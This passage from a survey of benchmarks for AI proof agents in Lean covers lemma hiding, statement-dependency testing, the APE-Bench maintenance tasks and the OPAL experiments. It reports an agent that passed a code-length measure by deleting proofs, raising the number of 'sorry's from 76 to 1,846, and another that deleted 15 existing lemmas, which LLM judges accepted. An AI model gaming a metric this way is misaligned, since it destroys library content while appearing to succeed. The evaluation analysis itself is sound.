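Hiding the auxiliary lemmas in RLMEval cut the best model's total from 80 proofs to 47. A weakness of this method is that the amount of help it removes depends on the blueprint. The method hides 86 percent of the theorems in the Carleson project but only 16 percent in the project on exponent 3, so the projects do not pose the same kind of task.

A harder version gives the agent a substantial theorem with no project built around it. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.7, the same language model as Aria. The agent proved 10 of the 23 Lean theorems in FormalQualBench, with checks on the original statement and the axioms. That is 43 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 26 to 63 percent because the set is so small. It also proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, so weakness at Lean alone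 does not explain the failures. The agents, budgets and subject matter differ too much for a direct comparison with Iris, but the same language model can complete an entire library one lemma at a time and still fail on more than half of a set of harder theorems.

Lean's public leaderboard collects problems of this kind on a larger scale: hard theorems that mostly use Mathlib's existing definitions, preferably with a known proof in ordinary language. Axiom Prover led one version of the leaderboard with 264 solved problems. Outside participants submit the solutions, so a problem that an agent has not solved may be one that nobody tried with it. The organiser usually dropped a problem if the prover Aristotle could solve it with a single query. This keeps the set hard but, as the organiser acknowledges, puts Aristotle at a disadvantage.

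A single test can also vary how much help the agent gets. *Live lean triathlon* distinguishes tasks that provide only the formal statement, tasks that add formally stated intermediate lemmas, and tasks that provide an informal proof to translate. Comparing an agent's scores on the same theorems under all three conditions would show how much the agent depends on each kind of help.

### Judging a theorem by the proofs that use it

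In *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*, Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) have the model write the formal statement, which all the tests described so far supply. The model receives a description of a theorem in ordinary language and produces a formal statement with a proof. The harness replaces the original theorem in the library with the model's version and recompiles every later theorem that depends on it. The answer counts as correct only if all of them still compile.

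Using a theorem in later proofs can catch an error that the kernel cannot. A model asked to prove that addition is commutative might write `a + b = a + b`, which is true but useless. The kernel accepts it, but a later proof that uses the theorem to swap two numbers will fail.

The benchmark has 2,206 problems from five Lean repositories, with an average of 41 dependent theorems each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 18 models. With one attempt per problem, 80.3 percent of its answers compiled on their own, but only 38.9 percent left all the dependent theorems intact. On a harder subset of 389 problems, 68.3 percent of GPT-5's answers compiled on their own, and 3.4 percent left all the dependent theorems intact.

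The test can reject a good answer because the later proofs were written for the original wording. In the toy library, `add_0` states `n + 0 = n`. An agent that wrote `n = n + 0` would have proved the same fact, but the human proof of `mul_left` would break because rewriting with the new version no longer removes the zero. A person would fix this by reversing the rewrite. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a wrong statement may pass if few later proofs depend on it.

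The selection of theorems is also narrow. A single textbook repository supplies 1,564 of the 2,206 problems, or 71 percent. The method cannot test a theorem that nothing else uses, so it excludes the final result of many projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished only one point ahead of GPT-5-mini, and it may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the descriptions that all the models worked from.

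### Maintaining a repository

People who maintain a library also add groups of related lemmas, generalise old ones and replace long proofs with automation. *APE-Bench* (Xin, Yuan et al., 2026) turns such changes into tasks. The reported version has 100 tasks, based on changes to Mathlib from one week in January 2026. One task asks the agent to automate the proof that the square-root function is continuous and to add three lemmas about its behaviour at infinity. The result must compile, and at least two of three language-model judges must agree that it fulfils the instructions without unnecessary changes.

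The researchers ran the same three models on theorem-proving tasks from the Mathlib part of miniCTX, with a limit of $3 per task in both cases.

| Model | Mathlib theorems in miniCTX | Maintenance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 24% |

Scores near the top on isolated theorems evidently do not carry over to maintenance. But the two columns also use different standards of success, since a maintenance task can fail because a judge objects to its scope. The spending limit also affects the ranking, because the two more expensive models often made faster progress per step early on but reached it sooner.

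The judges are the weakest part of the test. They agreed with an expert on 58 of 64 solutions, all of which had supposedly compiled. But in one case all three accepted a file that broke off in the middle of a theorem and, according to the expert, could not compile. In another, they accepted a correct addition from an agent that had also deleted 15 existing lemmas. GPT-5.2 served as judge and was also one of the models tested.

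A purely numerical score requires no subjective judgment, but an agent can improve it by removing content the library needs. *OPAL* describes a task in which an agent had to shorten code in the Lean project on Fermat's Last Theorem. In one experiment without the rules that normally protect the library's content, the agent deleted proofs, raising the number of `sorry`s from 76 to 1,846, and passed on the length measure. The same work failed under the full rules.

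Another *OPAL* experiment shows that much of this work lies outside individual proofs. When the agent could change only the bodies of proofs, it could not solve 17 of 30 tasks, because these involved duplicated results, imports or other problems that spanned several files. But the restriction helped in two projects where the freer agent had failed, because it prevented the kinds of edits that had caused problems.

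### When regeneration is the right test

The best argument for proof regeneration is that filling in proofs is real work, which somebody has to do after an expert writes the definitions and theorems. *SorryDB* describes this as the usual workflow in Lean, where people write statements and outlines first and fill the gaps later. According to Kan and colleagues, one difficult Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days. An agent that does this work saves a great deal of skilled labour even if it never suggests a definition.

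Regenerating proofs is especially close to real use when some proofs in an existing library have stopped working, for example after an update to the proof assistant. The statements and supporting lemmas are still available, as they are in the test. A benchmark that hid those lemmas would make the task harder than the actual repair. Small lemmas should count too, because each broken one stops the library from compiling.

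The match is weaker while a project is still growing. Some of its statements will turn out to be false, and some of the lemmas needed for the final proofs will not exist yet. A tester can reproduce part of this situation from a project's version history by starting the agent from the last version in which the theorem was stated but not proved, with only the lemmas that existed then. Because contributors later completed the proof, the tester would know the statement is provable, as long as it has not changed since. The agent would have to find any missing lemmas itself, and would need permission to add them.
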